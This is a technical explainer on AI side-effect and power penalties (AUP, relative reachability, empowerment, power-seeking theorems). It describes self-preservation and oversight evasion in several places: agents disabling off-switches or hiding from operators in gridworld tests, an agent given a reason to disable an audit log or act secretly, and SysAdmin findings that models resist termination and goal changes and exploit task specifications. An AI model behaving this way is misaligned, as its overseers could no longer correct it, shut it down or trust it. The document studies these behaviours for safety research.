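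A designer who does not know which outcomes matter could choose the auxiliary reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, where each function gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 such functions by default, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67.

Four of the environments tested side effects or bad incentives. Two were versions of the box and vase environments, with a crate as the box. In the third, a person paced across the agent's path. In the fourth, a pallet moved towards a person and the agent could block it. The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if the agent caused the side effect.

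The agents that learned without a model explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed their best estimates for another 2,000. The other agents with a penalty had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, learned without a model | passes | passes | passes | passes |
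| AUP with rollouts | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The table is not evidence that attainable utility is a better deviation measure than relative reachability. Both measures fail the vase test with the inaction baseline, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and absolute differences.

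More surprisingly, the method worked with random rewards, and five were enough. Turner and colleagues reasoned that if the attainable values of different rewards were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". They therefore concluded that attainable values tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals usually preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

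Random rewards would also penalize gaining the access key, but they would hardly distinguish a key to one extra file from a key to nine. In the closing case, an agent without the key can choose between two states, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. With a key that opens all ten files, it can choose the best of 2,048 states, which averages almost 1. Ignoring the time it takes to get there, the agent gains about 0.33 per step for each auxiliary reward. With a key that opens only file 2, it can choose the best of eight states, which averages 8/9, a gain of 0.22. With one auxiliary reward per file instead, the penalty is 882 for the ten-file key and 98 for the key to file 2.

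Turner and colleagues speculated that a few auxiliary rewards somewhat related to the task would make an agent behave cautiously in environments where it sees only part of its surroundings. They suggested training the agent on several tasks, such as handling vases, cleaning and operating equipment, then using the action values it learned as the auxiliary values for a more ambitious task. If the agent had previously learned to edit the payroll, these values could reflect the ability it gains from a key that opens the payroll.

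### One learned reward in SafeLife

Purely random rewards were impractical in SafeLife, the game of living and dying cells, because its levels have billions of states. Turner and colleagues instead used a single auxiliary reward that the system generated. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, then learned to reduce each image of the game to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.

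The agent then spent a million steps learning action values for this reward. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the game's own reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. Training took a million steps longer on one task, and the schedule was slightly different for the task with spawners. The comparison agent also used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but with no penalty.

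For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four sets of eight levels and usually trained five agents on each set. They measured side effects with Wainwright and Eckersley's earth-mover distance, applied to the green cells at the end of each episode. The table compares AUP with the agent with no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
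| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The penalty reduced damage in all four tasks and reduced the reward in only one. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of agents that act optimally, but not necessarily of those still learning. They suspect that the penalty also happened to guide learning, since the agent improved faster once the penalty applied.

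Turner and colleagues were less able to explain why one auxiliary reward worked so well. More auxiliary rewards had led to fewer side effects in the gridworlds, but SafeLife agents with four or eight rewards did poorly. Compressing the images to more than one number also usually increased the damage. The higher-dimensional rewards were harder to learn, so the penalty may have relied on bad estimates. The source of the reward mattered too. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random combination of pixels, side effects fell by 48 percent in the task with spawners but only slightly in the others.

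With a final penalty weight λ of 0.5, the agents became more cautious, and at higher values they eventually stopped moving. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP agents still caused less damage than agents trained without a penalty. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels used for training.

The reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the study appeared, were mostly favorable. One reviewer called the study ground-breaking but considered it a proof of concept, not a thorough comparison with competing methods. Another did not know what a given percentage reduction in the side-effect score would mean in a more realistic environment. A third pointed out that realistic environments may have no obvious no-op and may not allow long random exploration.

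None of the SafeLife tasks tested whether AUP discourages capability gains. The score counted only green cells, so an agent that became able to do much more without disturbing them would still have scored perfectly. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the method also penalizes increases in power, and asked for an example. The four gridworlds in the table above did not test this either, since they concerned a crate, a person, a vase and a pallet. Naiff and Goel write that AUP gives an agent a reason not to amass power or improve itself. The closing case supports this claim in theory, but the experiments on side effects provide no evidence for it.

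### A version based on beliefs

Turner and colleagues had not tried AUP where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends it to such settings. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh the objectives above it, whereas with an ordinary λ a large enough reward can always outweigh the impact penalty.

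The low-impact objective uses a list of k auxiliary functions u, each of which gives a state a value between 0 and 1. The agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Its penalty is

(1/k) · sum over i of |expected uᵢ before the action − expected uᵢ after the action|

Nayebi describes this as an extension of AUP, but the formula compares the values of the auxiliary functions in the states themselves, whereas AUP compares the most that the agent could obtain from those states. The formula is therefore another measure of state distance. In the access-key example, let uᵢ be 1 if file i is in its new version. Editing file 1 then has a penalty of 0.1, while copying the key has a penalty of 0 even in the closing case, because no file has changed yet.

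The designer can restore the missing part by choosing auxiliary functions that describe abilities, such as "the agent could switch file 7 on its next step". Nayebi does this for the off-switch, with a function that is 1 if the agent would actually shut down when a person told it to. For other abilities, the designer would again have to know in advance which ones to list. Nayebi's proofs do not require any particular choice of auxiliary functions.

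The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. For language models, Nayebi proposes computing the penalty from distances between a model's internal representations, which would take little extra computation. One open problem Nayebi lists is making such a measure work for agents that use tools for hours at a time.

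## Penalizing gains in ability as well as losses

In the closing case, AUP penalizes an agent heavily for copying the access key, while standard relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. The penalties differ because of one part of the formula, the function f that Krakovna and colleagues apply to each difference in value. They point out that a designer can choose f independently of whether the values are reachabilities or attainable utilities.

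### Losses, gains or both

Let D be the value in the baseline state minus the value in the actual state, for one target state or one auxiliary reward. D is positive if the agent has lost ability and negative if it has gained some. The designer can then count:

- only losses, with max(D, 0)
- losses and gains, with |D|
- only gains, with max(−D, 0)

The table applies each choice to the closing case, first when the agent copies the key and then when it deletes its copy. Reachability is undiscounted. Attainable utility uses one auxiliary reward per file, with γ = 0.99 and no scaling.

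| What counts | Copy: reachability | Copy: attainable utility | Delete: reachability | Delete: attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only losses | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 882 |
| Losses and gains | 0.999 | 882 | 0.999 | 882 |
| Only gains | 0.999 | 882 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures agree in every row, apart from their units. A designer who prefers relative reachability can therefore still penalize the agent for copying the key, and a version of AUP that counts only losses would not penalize the copying.

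The absolute difference is the sum of the other two functions, so a designer could also weight losses and gains separately. Standard relative reachability gives gains zero weight, and AUP weights losses and gains equally.

### Keeping an agent open to correction

Turner and colleagues admit that penalizing gains seems odd at first, because designers would not mind an agent becoming better at pursuing the correct reward. Their argument for it begins by describing reward design as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it, the designers notice mistakes and correct the reward, and the agent acts on the new version.

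Correcting an agent's reward works only if the agent can still do what the corrected reward asks and the designers can still make the correction. A penalty on losses of ability helps with the first requirement. For example, a factory robot that has not broken the equipment can use it properly after the correction. But the penalty does not discourage the robot from hiding when its operators come to switch it off.

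Suppose the operators are about to switch the robot off, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the robot is running. With γ = 0.99, the attainable utility is 0 if the robot does nothing and 100 if it hides and keeps running, so D is −100. Counting only losses gives a penalty of 0, while the other two choices give 100.

Suppose the robot switches itself off when nobody intends to switch it off. D is then +100, and counting only gains gives a penalty of 0. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no reason to shut itself down. Penalizing the absolute difference discourages both hiding from the operators and shutting down unprompted.

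### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues tested this argument in a gridworld called Correction. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two steps unless it first disables an off-switch by touching it. A yellow light appears one step before shutdown. The agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch. A hidden score subtracts 2 for disabling it, so an agent that does this and reaches the goal scores −1. The best outcome is a score of 0, which the agent gets if it leaves the switch alone and never finishes the task.

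This was part of an ablation study, in which researchers change individual parts of a method to see which ones matter. The AUP agents used the default weight of λ = 0.67, and relative reachability used 0.2.

| Agent | Baseline | What counts | Leaves the switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Losses and gains | yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Inaction since the start | Losses and gains | yes |
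| AUP, losses only | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Only losses | no |
| Relative reachability | Inaction since the start | Only losses | no |
| AUP, learned without a model | One no-op | Losses and gains | no |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Starting state | Losses and gains | no |
| No penalty | None | Nothing | no |

Full AUP simulates the agent disabling the switch and then waiting, and also the agent only waiting. The agent is still running at the end of the first simulation but is off by the end of the second, so disabling the switch greatly increases attainable utility. AUP with the inaction baseline passes for much the same reason, because an agent that had done nothing since the start would be off by then.

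The losses-only version of AUP uses the same simulations as full AUP but ignores the gain from avoiding shutdown. The two agents differ only in f, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. Relative reachability fails for the same reason, since it penalizes only losses and avoiding shutdown does not reduce what the agent can reach.

The agent that learned without a model counts gains in ability. It misses the gain from disabling the switch because it compares acting with a single no-op, and an agent that waits one step still has time to disable the switch.

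Turner and colleagues give the same explanation for the starting-state baseline. The attainable utilities at the start are already calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as well as possible for each auxiliary reward. That usually includes disabling the switch, so disabling it changes these utilities little.

These last two agents left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, which is too high for an agent to finish even a harmless task, so their success was much weaker than full AUP's.

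The results did not depend on the length of the simulations, provided they were long enough to include the relevant events, but the choice of what to simulate does matter. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent limited to no-ops (doing nothing) after its first action can jump but cannot plan its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action, while keeping no-ops for the baseline. The baseline no-ops are necessary for the off-switch test. If the baseline simulation also followed the policy of an agent that planned to disable the switch, the agent might disable it one step later and still be running at the end of both simulations.

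Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all their tests if it used absolute differences and the stepwise baseline. They inferred this from the failures of relative reachability and the two AUP variants that each changed one of these choices. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states more firmly that it would pass, but on the same evidence.

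### The same test with both measures

Krakovna and colleagues tested the same environment, which they called Survival Incentive, and their results support half of that prediction. They used the inaction baseline with three measures, which were relative reachability with and without discounting and attainable utility with discounting. For all three, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty used absolute differences, which count gains too.

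They did not test the stepwise baseline here because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, and this one was not deterministic. As a result, neither study tested the combination that Turner and colleagues recommended for relative reachability, the stepwise baseline with absolute differences, although absolute differences had worked with another baseline.

The two studies got different results with the starting-state baseline. AUP failed with it in the first study, but in the study by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty tested with it, including those that counted only losses. They suggest that this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The agent can never return to a state in which the switch works, and relative reachability counts this as a loss.

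Losing the states in which the switch still works would barely change the agent's attainable utility under Turner and colleagues' random auxiliary rewards. An agent that leaves the switch working can collect these rewards for only two steps before shutdown, so almost all of its attainable utility comes from states in which it has disabled the switch.

The penalty weights may also explain part of the disagreement. The starting-state agent in the first study would have passed with a weight above 1. Krakovna and colleagues chose each weight based on the hidden score it produced. In this environment, an agent counts as successful even if the weight is so high that it does nothing.

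The same tuning makes the failures with the inaction baseline more convincing. When only losses count, avoiding shutdown incurs almost no penalty, so raising the penalty's weight does not help. None of the eight weights tested prevented the agent from disabling the switch.

A penalty can pass the off-switch test without detecting the capability gain in the access-key example. Under the simple unreachability penalty, which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state, the agent also left the switch alone with both baselines. With the inaction baseline, this is presumably because an agent that has disabled its switch cannot get back to being off. But an agent that copies the access key can return to the baseline by deleting its copy, so without discounting, the penalty for copying is zero even in the closing case.

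The result also depends on how the environment represents an interruption. Krakovna and colleagues note that the difference between the two kinds of penalty disappears in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

### The cost of penalizing gains

Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains as well as losses can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses alone. Suppose there are only two states, vase intact and vase broken, and no discounting. If the agent breaks a safe vase, it can no longer reach one of the two states, so the penalty is 0.5. If it rescues the vase on the conveyor belt, which would otherwise have broken, it can reach one more state than in the baseline. Counting only losses gives a penalty of 0 for the rescue, but the absolute difference gives 0.5, the same as for breaking a vase.

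The agent still rescued the vase in the experiments because it received a reward of 50 for doing so. The penalty does more harm when the designer did not think to reward an improvement. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. They argue that it should do so, but an impact penalty would encourage it not to interfere. They concede that such large unexpected benefits may be unlikely. Smaller ones are easy to imagine, such as a delivery robot that could repair a broken elevator on its way past. The repair would let the robot reach more floors, so the penalty would increase even if everyone in the building wanted the elevator fixed.

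The measure can also penalize learning if the designer restricts it to policies that use only what the agent knows, so that it detects when the agent reads a password. It would then penalize the agent for learning to repair a database as well, because it cannot distinguish the learning that designers want from other learning.

An agent receives a small penalty for building tools if it could build them at any time, but a large penalty if the opportunity would otherwise disappear, for example when an engineer offers it access to a test server for one afternoon.

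The access-key example shows how much useful work this can prevent. Suppose the designer wants only file 7 updated and sets a reward of 3 for it. In the closing case, the agent has to copy the key to do this, and the scaled AUP penalty for copying is 9λ, so it will do the job only if λ is below about 0.33. But if the designer carelessly rewards every file, λ must be above about 3 to stop the agent from copying the key, so no single weight allows the useful job and also protects against that mistake.

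A narrower key makes this conflict less severe. A key that opens only file 7 has a scaled penalty of about λ, so with λ = 1 the agent gains about 2 by copying that key and updating the file. It would lose about 6 by using the ten-file key. If someone has issued a narrower key, the penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer the credential with the fewest extra permissions, which is also good practice in computer security.

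Rollouts can have another drawback, because they include people's reactions. If the staff would respond to the elevator repair by letting the robot into the upper-floor storerooms, the rollout after the repair would include that new access, and the penalty would be larger than for the repair alone. The robot would then have a reason to make the repair secretly, or to discourage the staff beforehand from giving it access. Once the repair is done, the stepwise baseline includes the staff's reaction, so the robot has no further reason to prevent it.

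### Counting only gains

If the main danger is an agent that becomes too powerful, penalizing its losses of ability seems unnecessary and can be harmful. With absolute differences, the agent incurs a penalty when it deletes a key it no longer needs or finishes a task that ends the episode. Counting only gains, as a later version of AUP does, would remove both penalties.

A gains-only penalty should also pass the off-switch test if it uses rollouts. Disabling the switch increases the agent's attainable utilities, so the penalty would be about the same as under full AUP. This prediction is based on the formula, not on experiments, because neither study included such a penalty.

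Penalizing only gains would let the agent do most of the damage that impact penalties are meant to prevent. Pushing the box into the corner or breaking a vase reduces the agent's options, so the penalty would be zero. It would also be zero if the agent erased the only backups of the ten files, because the agent would gain no ability, even though neither it nor anyone else could then restore the old versions.

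Some actions cause both a gain and a loss. An agent might overwrite the backups to make room for a large program it could not otherwise run. Penalizing only losses would miss the agent's new ability to run the program, while penalizing only gains would miss the loss of the backups. The absolute difference counts both, as long as it is calculated separately for the reachability of each state or the value of each reward. If the agent compared only its total attainable utility before and after, the gain and the loss could cancel out.

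One compromise is to weight gains and losses separately. In the closing case with undiscounted reachability and the careless reward for every file, a weight above about 27 on gains stops the agent from copying the key. If losses have the same weight, an agent that legitimately received the key would incur a penalty of about 27 for deleting it when its work was done. Lowering the weight on losses to 1 would reduce that penalty to about 1 and still give the agent some reason not to destroy the backups.

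Even so, the weight on losses might then be too small to prevent serious damage, and the weight on gains would still apply to useful abilities as well as dangerous ones. A gains-only penalty is therefore reasonable for a designer who has another way to prevent damage, such as secure backups and restricted permissions. Without such protection, the case for also penalizing losses is stronger.

### From an off-switch to keys, code and computing power

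Avoiding shutdown is an unusually large gain in ability. As Turner and colleagues note, an agent that is off cannot pursue any objective, so staying on changes its ability to pursue almost all of them. A key usually affects fewer objectives. With random auxiliary rewards, copying the ten-file key in the closing case raises the best reward the agent can get per step from an average of about 0.67 to almost 1. Avoiding shutdown when it already has the key would raise that reward from 0 to almost 1, an increase about three times as large. A penalty that detects when an agent avoids shutdown might therefore be too weak to discourage it from taking a key.

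The off-switch also resembles only the closing case, since the agent has two steps to act before it loses all its options. Most scripts and rented machines are closer to the open case, so the agent may receive only a small penalty for acquiring them, even if it then uses them to do far more.

Detecting the gain also depends on predicting the deadline. The planning agents had a perfect model, in which the shutdown was certain. To detect the gain from a credential, an agent's model would have to predict that an administrator will log out or revoke access. The agent that learned without a model failed the test even in this small environment, which suggests that software agents without a reliable simulator of their surroundings may fail too.

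The environments are also very small. Turner's thesis describes gridworlds of this kind as having dozens of states, deterministic dynamics and one immediate side effect per level, whereas SafeLife has billions of states, random events and many opportunities for damage that unfolds over time. None of the SafeLife tasks had an off-switch, so AUP's results there do not show that penalizing gains works at the larger scale.

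The off-switch test also cannot measure how much penalizing gains interferes with useful work, because its best outcome is for the agent to leave its task unfinished. A more informative test would let the agent complete its task with or without the extra ability. In a first version, based on the access-key example, the agent could earn its intended reward by editing file 1, but a mistake in the reward function would give it a reason to copy the key and change the other nine files. A second version could require the key for a legitimate update to file 7. A penalty that kept the agent from copying the key by stopping all activity would leave file 1 unedited in the first version, and one that prevented every gain in ability would block the update to file 7 in the second.

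## Empowerment, power and whose abilities count

Relative reachability and AUP describe an agent's abilities through a list of states or rewards. *Empowerment*, a measure from information theory, and *power*, the average attainable utility over many reward functions, each reduce those abilities to a single number. Both increase when the agent copies the access key in the closing case. But a penalty on either one limits only the agent's abilities, and a designer may care more about what people can still do.

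### Empowerment

Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the future state. For a horizon of n steps, it is

empowerment(s) = max over p of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's next n actions, S′ is the state that follows them, and p assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions. I is the *mutual information*, the amount by which learning S′ reduces an observer's uncertainty about A. If a switch always controls a lamp, it gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, the agent has about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the agent does, the agent has no empowerment.

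When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In the closing case, an agent without the key can either do nothing or switch file 1, so it has two possible next states and 1 bit of empowerment. With the key, it can do nothing, switch any of the ten files or delete its copy, so it has 12 possible next states and log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of empowerment.

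| Steps ahead | Closing case, no key | Closing case, with key | Open case, no key | Open case, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 or more | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

In the open case, the gain is measurable only over a short horizon, because a long one gives the agent time to fetch the key first. A designer who wants to penalize copying here therefore needs a short horizon, but that also penalizes trivial moves. For example, a robot that walks from the corner of an empty grid to the middle raises its number of possible next squares from three to five, a gain of about 0.7 bits.

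Over a long horizon, empowerment grows by one bit for each extra file. Suppose again that the designer has carelessly set a reward of 3 for each updated file. In the closing case, the key adds 10 bits and lets the agent earn 27 more reward, so a weight β above 2.7 stops the agent from copying it. If the key opened 99 other files, it would add 100 bits and let the agent earn 297 more, so β would have to exceed 2.97. With a one-step horizon, the same change would raise the necessary weight from about 10 to about 52.

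### Objections to penalizing empowerment

Researchers more often reward empowerment than penalize it. Amodei and colleagues note that agents that maximize empowerment avoid walls and pick up keys without any other reward. They also considered penalizing empowerment, but gave three reasons why a simple penalty would not work.

Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the future, regardless of how much is at stake. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes gives an agent only 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a switch for a desk lamp.

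Conversely, if someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment even if nobody reads the notes. An audit log has the same effect. Suppose an agent without the key works for ten steps, and a log records whether it switched file 1 at each step. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment if the state leaves out the log, but 10 bits if the state includes it, because the agent can produce 2¹⁰ different logs. That is almost as many bits as the key would give it. An agent penalized for its empowerment then has a reason to disable the log, although people may need it to check the agent's work.

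Amodei and colleagues also warn that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Breaking the vase reduces the agent's possible futures from two to one, which lowers its empowerment from 1 bit to 0.

This last objection applies to a penalty on the *level* of empowerment. A penalty on the absolute change in empowerment, compared with a no-op, would discourage both breaking the vase and disabling the log. A penalty on gains alone would not discourage either act, but it would no longer reward them. Neither alternative helps with the button.

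An agent can also have equal empowerment in two environments that give it different options. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example similar to this pair of buildings. In both, the agent enters one of two front rooms and then one of two back rooms, where it stays. In the first building, each front room leads to only one back room. In the second, each front room leads to both. At any horizon, the agent can end up in either of two rooms, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings. But if one reward is in the left front room and another is in the right back room, the agent may be able to collect both only in the second building.

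In another of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value. They suggest that measuring information about the agent's whole path, instead of its final state, might solve such problems.

### Power as average attainable utility

Turner and colleagues prefer a measure based on rewards. They define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of (V_R(s) − R(s))

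V_R(s) is the attainable utility of state s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward in s whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step.

Suppose each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent can reach any of n states within one step and stay there, its power is n/(n + 1), the average value of the highest of the n rewards.

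In the closing case, an agent without the key has a power of 2/3 for any discount factor γ. With the key, its power is 12/13, or about 0.92, when γ is close to 0, because only the next state matters, and approaches 2,048/2,049 as γ approaches 1. In the open case, the key raises power from 3/4 to 12/13 when γ is close to 0 and makes almost no difference when γ is close to 1. The discount factor thus plays much the same role as the horizon in empowerment, but it gives later steps less weight instead of ignoring everything after a cutoff.

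Power also distinguishes the two buildings, because it counts rewards along the way. But like the AUP penalty, power with random rewards hardly increases with the number of files the key opens. To stop the agent with the careless reward from copying the key, β would have to exceed about 81 for the ten-file key and about 891 for the hundred-file key, even with γ close to 1.

The designer can average over other reward functions, and the measured power depends heavily on which ones. With one reward function per file, power grows in proportion to the number of files the key opens, as the AUP penalty does. If the only reward function rewards the agent for being switched off, the off state has the highest power. The button that cuts electricity to a million homes counts for more than a lamp switch only if some reward functions give those homes more weight.

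The definition also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but this hardly means you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version that uses the policies the agent would actually follow for each reward.

In one example, an agent can end in any of five final states, but it can reach two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform random rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned how to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 with full knowledge. This version of power counts reading a password as a capability gain, which relative reachability missed.

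### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner and colleagues used their definition to examine the claim that intelligent agents tend to seek power whatever their goals. They proved that in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They acknowledge that this does not prove that advanced AI systems will seek power.

The results assume a finite Markov decision process in which the agent sees the whole state, receives rewards that depend only on the state, and acts optimally. The environment must also have a kind of symmetry, in which relabeling the states turns the options that follow one action into some or all of the options that follow another.

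"Most" is defined here by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. For any reward function, at least half of the shuffles that favor one action over the other must favor the action with more options. For example, an agent can go left and be switched off, or go right and stay in room A or room B, and the three final states have rewards of 0, 1 and 5 in some order. Going left is optimal only in the two of the six possible orders where being switched off has the reward of 5, so going right is optimal in the other four.

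Turner and colleagues proved that under such conditions, for any discount factor, the action that leaves more options open tends both to give more power and to be optimal. When only the long-run average reward matters, they needed less symmetry to show that an optimal agent tends to avoid any single state it can never leave, such as shutdown, if it could end up in several others. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

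The access-key example shows how little follows for a *particular* reward. Suppose the agent in the closing case cares only about its long-run average reward. If all 2,048 states have different rewards, an agent without the key can reach the best one in only 2 of every 2,048 shuffles, so it almost always needs the key. Now let the reward be 1 when file 1 is new and 0 otherwise, so that half of the states have a reward of 1. The agent then needs the key only if both states it can reach without the key have a reward of 0, which happens in about a quarter of the shuffles. In the designer's actual arrangement, one of those two states has a reward of 1, so the agent has no use for the key.

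Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick reward functions at random, but they think it may be hard to find ones that avoid harmful power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the more general approach of assigning probabilities to reward functions and using them to calculate how likely each action is to be optimal. Counting all shuffles equally is only one way to assign those probabilities.

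An action can give more power than another and still be less likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet going northeast is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. This can happen because power averages the size of the rewards, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best.

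Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to many non-optimal decision-making procedures, provided that changing their parameters can direct them toward different outcomes. It also proves that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

Philosophers have questioned how much such theorems predict. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to them, using Turner and colleagues' theorem as one of two main cases. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options. For example, one credential might open the payroll and another the company calendar. Neither gives the agent everything the other does, so a tendency to seek power doesn't help predict which one it will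 take. The tendency is more predictive when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, since that option includes almost all the others.

### Estimates for language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states of a website, so Song and colleagues developed a way to estimate empowerment from recorded text. They measure *effective* empowerment, which is the information carried by the actions the agent actually chooses, rather than the maximum over all possible ways of choosing. They convert the text of pages and actions into lists of numbers. Neural networks then learn to match each page with pages the agent saw later, once given the agent's action and once without it. The estimate is based on how much knowing the action improves the matching.

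In small text-based games, where empowerment can be calculated directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered GPT-4o-mini's estimate in a gridworld from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. Simply asking a language model to score empowerment gave values 10 to 25 times too high.

On four simulated websites, GPT-4o averaged between 0.46 and 0.71 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.36 to 0.55 for OpenAI's o3. But o3 completed slightly more tasks, 99 of 655 to GPT-4o's 92, though it often took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward. Empowerment was closely related to discounted reward on three of the websites, but not on the fourth, a shop where many tasks required reasoning about prices.

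Two of the failures are informative for impact penalties. In a customer-service test for an airline, the estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. In a similar test for a retailer, where every model failed almost all tasks, the smaller models had higher estimates. They invented many invalid tool calls, and each call produced a different error message. These messages recorded the agent's actions without giving it any useful control, which is a practical example of Amodei and colleagues' objection about the note-taker.

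In the other case, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated Reddit site for outside websites in 43 of 106 runs. This raised its empowerment estimate while it failed its tasks, so Song and colleagues treat the result as a distortion. For a designer worried about capability gains, though, a high estimate for an agent that has left its test environment would be a useful warning.

Effective empowerment is still a poor basis for a penalty on unused abilities. An agent that has copied the access key but keeps editing only file 1 carries no more information into the future than before, so its effective empowerment does not increase. The method also needs many recorded runs, so it suits monitoring better than deciding in advance whether an agent may take a new credential.

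Other tests measure whether agents want more power rather than how much they have. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had language models administer a realistic Linux system and looked for behavior such as acquiring resources, avoiding oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. After using human-labeled examples to correct for errors, they estimated rates between 0 and about 5 percent, depending on the model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power. They found more pronounced problems with models exploiting flaws in task specifications and resisting changes to their goals. A low rate is reassuring about an agent's inclinations, but an administrator's account gives even a well-behaved agent a very large set of options.

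### Why limiting the agent might protect people

Every measure so far has concerned the agent's own abilities. TurnTrout defends this focus in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, which proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A catastrophe here is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. It is *objective* if it does this to agents with many different goals, as an asteroid strike does.

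The conjecture rests on two claims. One is that as long as people keep control over the future, they can still achieve much of what they value, even after setbacks. The other is that realistic agents have reason to take control from people only to gain power for their own goals. If both are true, an agent that doesn't gain from acquiring power has little reason to cause a catastrophe, and a designer can protect people without first working out what they value.

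TurnTrout uses two agents, Ogre and Giant, to explain why one agent's gain can be another's loss. Each is rewarded for its own power. Their reward functions are identical, but they compete because both need the same resources. Turner and colleagues concede that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power from others. An agent may gain power without doing so, for example by copying a key and leaving the original in place.

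Suppose that in the closing case an administrator also needs the key to edit files 2 to 10, and that there is only one original key. The table compares three acts with doing nothing.

| First step | Files the agent can edit | Files the administrator can edit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the key | +9 | 0 |
| Take the only key | +9 | −9 |
| Destroy the only key | 0 | −9 |

The conjecture fits the second row, where the agent takes something from the administrator to use it. A penalty on the agent's power discourages this, but it doesn't discourage what happens in the third row, because the agent was going to lose its chance at the key anyway. An agent might destroy the key by accident, or because deleting a folder is the quickest way to free up disk space.

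TurnTrout accepts that not every catastrophe comes from power-seeking. An AI that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war, and an agent could have the goal of harming people. The conjecture is about what usually makes catastrophic policies optimal.

Its wording also differs from what TurnTrout meant, as a commenter pointed out in the Alignment Forum thread *Human values are complicated and fragile*. The intended claim was that if an optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. To conclude that a penalty on power prevents catastrophe, one needs the stronger claim that catastrophe would have few other causes. Similarly, if people tend to arrive late because of traffic, it doesn't follow that everyone would be on time on empty roads.

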